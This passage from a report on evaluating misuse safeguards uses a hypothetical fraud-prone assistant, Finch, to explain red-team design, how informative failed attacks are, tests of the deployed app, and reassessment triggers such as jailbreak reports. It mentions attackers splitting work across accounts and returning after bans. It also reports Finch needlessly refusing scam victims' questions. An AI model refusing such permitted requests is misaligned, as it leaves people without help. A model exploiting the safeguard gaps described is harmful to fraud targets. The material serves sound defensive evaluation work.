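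Finch needlessly refuses or blocks something in 12 of the 400 conversations (3%) before the change to the monitoring and in 20 (5%) after it. Most of the new cases involve people who pasted the same scam email to ask whether it was genuine. The monitoring linked them as if they were working together.

If 200,000 honest conversations a month touch on fraud, the extra two points would affect 4,000 of them, including conversations with victims. The company has to weigh that against the 130 extra hours it imposes on each organised group. It could also try to remove the cause, for example by ignoring text that users paste in and label as suspicious. But attackers could exploit that exception, so the company would have to repeat the attack tests.

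Biosecurity researchers already report the two kinds of error together. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests and whether they allow safe ones. GovAI likewise asks developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts.

### Independent testers and the deployed product

Finch's maker hires both specialist teams from outside and has a third organisation check its calculations. AISI recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Independence is easier to judge if the testers publish their own rules, as SecureBio does in principles that build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

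The results still depend on whom the company hires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly influence what it finds. The company therefore starts by checking that each team can break a copy of Finch with the conversation classifier switched off.

Passing this check isn't enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a failed attack is informative only if the attack would succeed more often against an unsafe system than against a safe one. If a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If it would instead break 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5. An attack success rate can't distinguish these two teams, because it doesn't show how they would do against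 a system of the other kind.

Testers may submit a collected answer for grading every five minutes, an option Clymer and colleagues describe. Real fraudsters get no such feedback, so the grading gives testers an advantage and makes the estimate of attackers' effort more cautious.

Most of the tests use a copy of the app with the same model, system prompt, classifier and settings as the public version. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that developers test safeguards separately to locate a weakness, and together because this can reveal faults that appear only when the parts interact. The company therefore asks five testers to attack the public app from ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. The testers find that a ban takes effect immediately in the copy but after a day in the public app. This gives an attacker an extra day on each account, so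 the company has to correct its estimates or speed up the bans before it publishes the claim.

### When the claim stops being valid

The fourth step is to plan regular reassessment. The company decides in advance which events will end or suspend the claim, because it will be under pressure to find excuses to keep the claim once the product is earning money.

| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
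| New model, system prompt, default setting or classifier | Ends the claim for the changed product until the automated tests and five free-choice testers have covered it |
| New feature, such as memory or tools | Adds the missing row to the coverage table and tests it before launch |
| Change to sign-up checks or bans | Repeats the test of how long a banned user needs to return |
| New kind of attack | Adds a row, and suspends the claim if the attack needs fewer hours than the current best method |
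| Jailbreak report in the top two levels of a published severity scale | Withdraws the claim the same day, then fixes the fault or restricts the product within three days |
| 30 June 2027 | Lets the claim expire |

Changes to settings are easy to overlook because the product keeps its name. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a different setting, such as a lower reasoning effort, can alter the same model's test results, and that published results don't always mention the setting. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which covers systems of several AI agents, calls for recertification after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules.

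That rule, applied literally, could stop a company from correcting a spelling mistake in its system prompt. Finch's maker therefore repeats only the automated tests after small changes, and hires human testers again if the results get worse. Automated tests could miss a weakness that people would find, so the company also runs the full set of tests on every version at least once every six months.

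The three-day limit is much stricter than the one month in Clymer and colleagues' example, which leaves faster harms as an open problem. Fraud is one such harm, since the simulated buyers who paid in the marketplace experiment usually did so by the third turn. If someone published a method that made Finch's safeguards useless, an organised group could save up to 17 hours of work in three days but more than 170 in a month.

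The company also needs to hear about new methods, and its reporting channel provides part of the continuing evidence that the AI Security Institute recommends. But a lack of reports isn't evidence of safety, because fraudsters who find a method that works have good reason to keep it secret.

### What the plan costs a smaller developer

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialist teams | 840 | £84,000 |
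| Twenty individual testers | 400 | £16,000 |
| Fraud investigators | 100 | £8,000 |
| Automated and harmless conversations | | £7,000 |
| **Total** | | **£115,000** |

A large developer would hardly notice this sum, but it might be more than a start-up spends on safety in a year. It covers only one kind of harm in one version of one product.

Automated conversations are among the least expensive items, so cost is a weak reason for testing only single prompts. Much of what a small company needs is also free. Zhang and colleagues have published the code of MT-JailBench, which lets a tester keep the turns, retries and judge fixed. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates error bars, including for clustered and paired results. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the source of the five steps, comes with a short template. Clymer and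 colleagues write that a developer needs to measure only once, for a given set of identity checks, how long it takes to replace a banned account, and may find the answer in existing studies.

Fraud is also a relatively easy harm to test for. According to Kaur, 458 harmless replies in a row multiply the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by ten. For harms that occur in about one reply in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless replies wouldn't double the odds that the rate is half that high. A small company that worries about such rare harms should spend its money on skilled testers or on restricting what the product can do.

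If Finch's maker hired fewer people, it would have to make a weaker claim. With eight individual testers instead of 20, it could rule out only that more than 31% of similarly skilled people would save time, compared with 14% in the full plan. Hiring one specialist for two weeks instead of two teams for four weeks would save £77,000, but the specialist might have missed the method that split the work across accounts. The maker would then have to write that it doesn't know how much time an organised group could save.

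A small company that builds on a larger developer's model can use that developer's tests to support a claim about the model under the settings tested. Those tests don't cover the company's own system prompt, filters or account rules, so it would still have to run the automated conversations and the harmless ones on its own product.
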